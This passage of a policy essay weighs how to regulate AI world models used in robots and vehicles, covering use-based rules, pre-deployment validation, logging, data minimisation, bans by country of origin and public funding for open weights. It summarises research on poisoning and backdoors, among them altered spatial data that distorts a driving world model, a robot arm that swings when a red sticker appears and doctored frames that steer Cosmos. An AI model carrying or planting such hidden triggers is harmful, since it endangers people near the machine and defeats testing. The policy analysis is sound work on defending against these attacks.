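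### Rules for models or rules for uses

Zhang and colleagues divide world models into renderers, which show what a scene looks like, simulators, which model how it behaves, and planners, which choose actions. But they argue that any legal threshold based on these categories would be easy to game and would soon be out of date, because new models combine all three. They want safeguards to depend on use, with stricter rules the closer a system comes to physical action. For example, the same model would need little testing if used to draw concept art but a lot if used in a warehouse arm.

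Rules based on how a model is used would cover latent models, since a robot that relies on one can injure people whether or not the model outputs video. They would do less to stop poisoning, which happens long before anyone knows how the model will be used. If these were the only rules, the developer might have no duty to record where its clips came from, while the robot maker would have to investigate data it has never seen. Rules on use work best alongside a basic record-keeping duty for every developer of a widely shared model, whatever the model outputs.

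Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment*, a July 2026 post, responds to the brief by Zhang and colleagues. It proposes that before anyone relies on a system that a world model has trained, tested or guided, the deployer should establish that the model is valid for that purpose. The post treats poisoned training data as one way an attacker could make the model invalid. It puts the burden of proof on the deployer, whereas *The Foundry Problem* would make the original developer liable for structural defects. The two proposals are compatible if the robot maker has to test the model and the developer pays for hidden faults that reasonable testing couldn't find.

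Validating a model for a particular use is a good way to find errors such as misjudged grip on wet roads, but it will miss a backdoor if no test scene contains the trigger.

Tran is more doubtful about testing before deployment and mostly poses questions for policymakers. The US Defense Department's testing manual, for example, covers the finished system but not whether the simulated world used to train it was trustworthy. Tran's primer describes an experiment in which researchers altered the spatial data fed to a driving world model. They produced the distortion they wanted in up to 55 percent of the resulting videos, and a system trained on corrupted videos planned about 20 percent worse. If tests can't catch such faults, Tran suggests, regulators may have to rely more on monitoring, recalls and liability after deployment.

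But under that approach, the first evidence may be an injury. It also requires good records, because a backdoor can leave no sign afterwards. In one test by Riaño and colleagues, the robot arm returned to normal as soon as the trigger disappeared. Zhang and colleagues and Stanford Law School both call for a time-stamped log of what a machine perceived, what state it inferred and what it did. From this log, an investigator could see that a red sticker came into view just before the arm swung left.

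Some of these proposals conflict. To protect privacy, Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers delete unnecessary raw sensor data once they have validated a simulator. Chatellier similarly stresses the EU principle of data minimisation, which requires developers to decide before training which personal data they need. But investigators can't search deleted footage for a trigger they learn about later. Keeping hashes and collection records is a partial compromise, because these can identify clips from a suspicious account but not show what was in them.

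### Chinese components and open weights

A government could also restrict models by country of origin, for example by barring Chinese open-weight models from public contracts and sensitive infrastructure. This would be easier to do before companies have built products on those models.

There is a reasonable argument for considering where a developer is based. A government may be able to compel a company to alter a model or keep quiet about a fault, and no scanner can reliably find a hidden backdoor. A buyer who can't verify a model has to rely partly on trust in its developer, and that trust depends in part on whether a court could hold the developer responsible. Some evidence also supports the concern about influence on training data. Waight and colleagues found that Chinese state media had skewed language models, but the chatbots they compared included American ones, which had learned from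 the same web.

Country of origin is a poor test of a model's integrity. Anyone in the world can upload doctored video that an American developer then collects. An attacker can also tamper with a copy of an American model and share it under a similar name. A Chinese model, meanwhile, may be sound. There is no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model from any country.

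Such a ban is especially hard to apply to world models. The Nano and Super versions of Cosmos 3 come from NVIDIA, an American company, but build on Alibaba's components. A strict ban might cover these flagship models and every robot policy built on them, while a ban based only on who released the model would miss the Alibaba components. Either way, an agency would need a record of what each model contains, which it could then use to test the components that concern it.

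Zhang and colleagues argue that public money should support open world-model weights, training recipes and evaluation tools so that universities, small companies and city agencies don't depend on a few large firms. Their institute has received funding from NVIDIA and Google, and one co-author, Fei-Fei Li, runs the world-model company World Labs. They disclose both facts in the brief and say the research was independent.

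Open weights also have a direct security benefit, because users can test the models they depend on. Rathbun and colleagues could show that doctored frames steer Cosmos because they could download and study it, and outsiders couldn't have run the same experiment on Genie 3. The same access would help a criminal prepare such frames, but for world models the benefit seems worth that risk. However, downloading Cosmos 3 doesn't reveal which websites its video came from, so a government that funds open models could require developers to disclose their data sources as a condition of funding.
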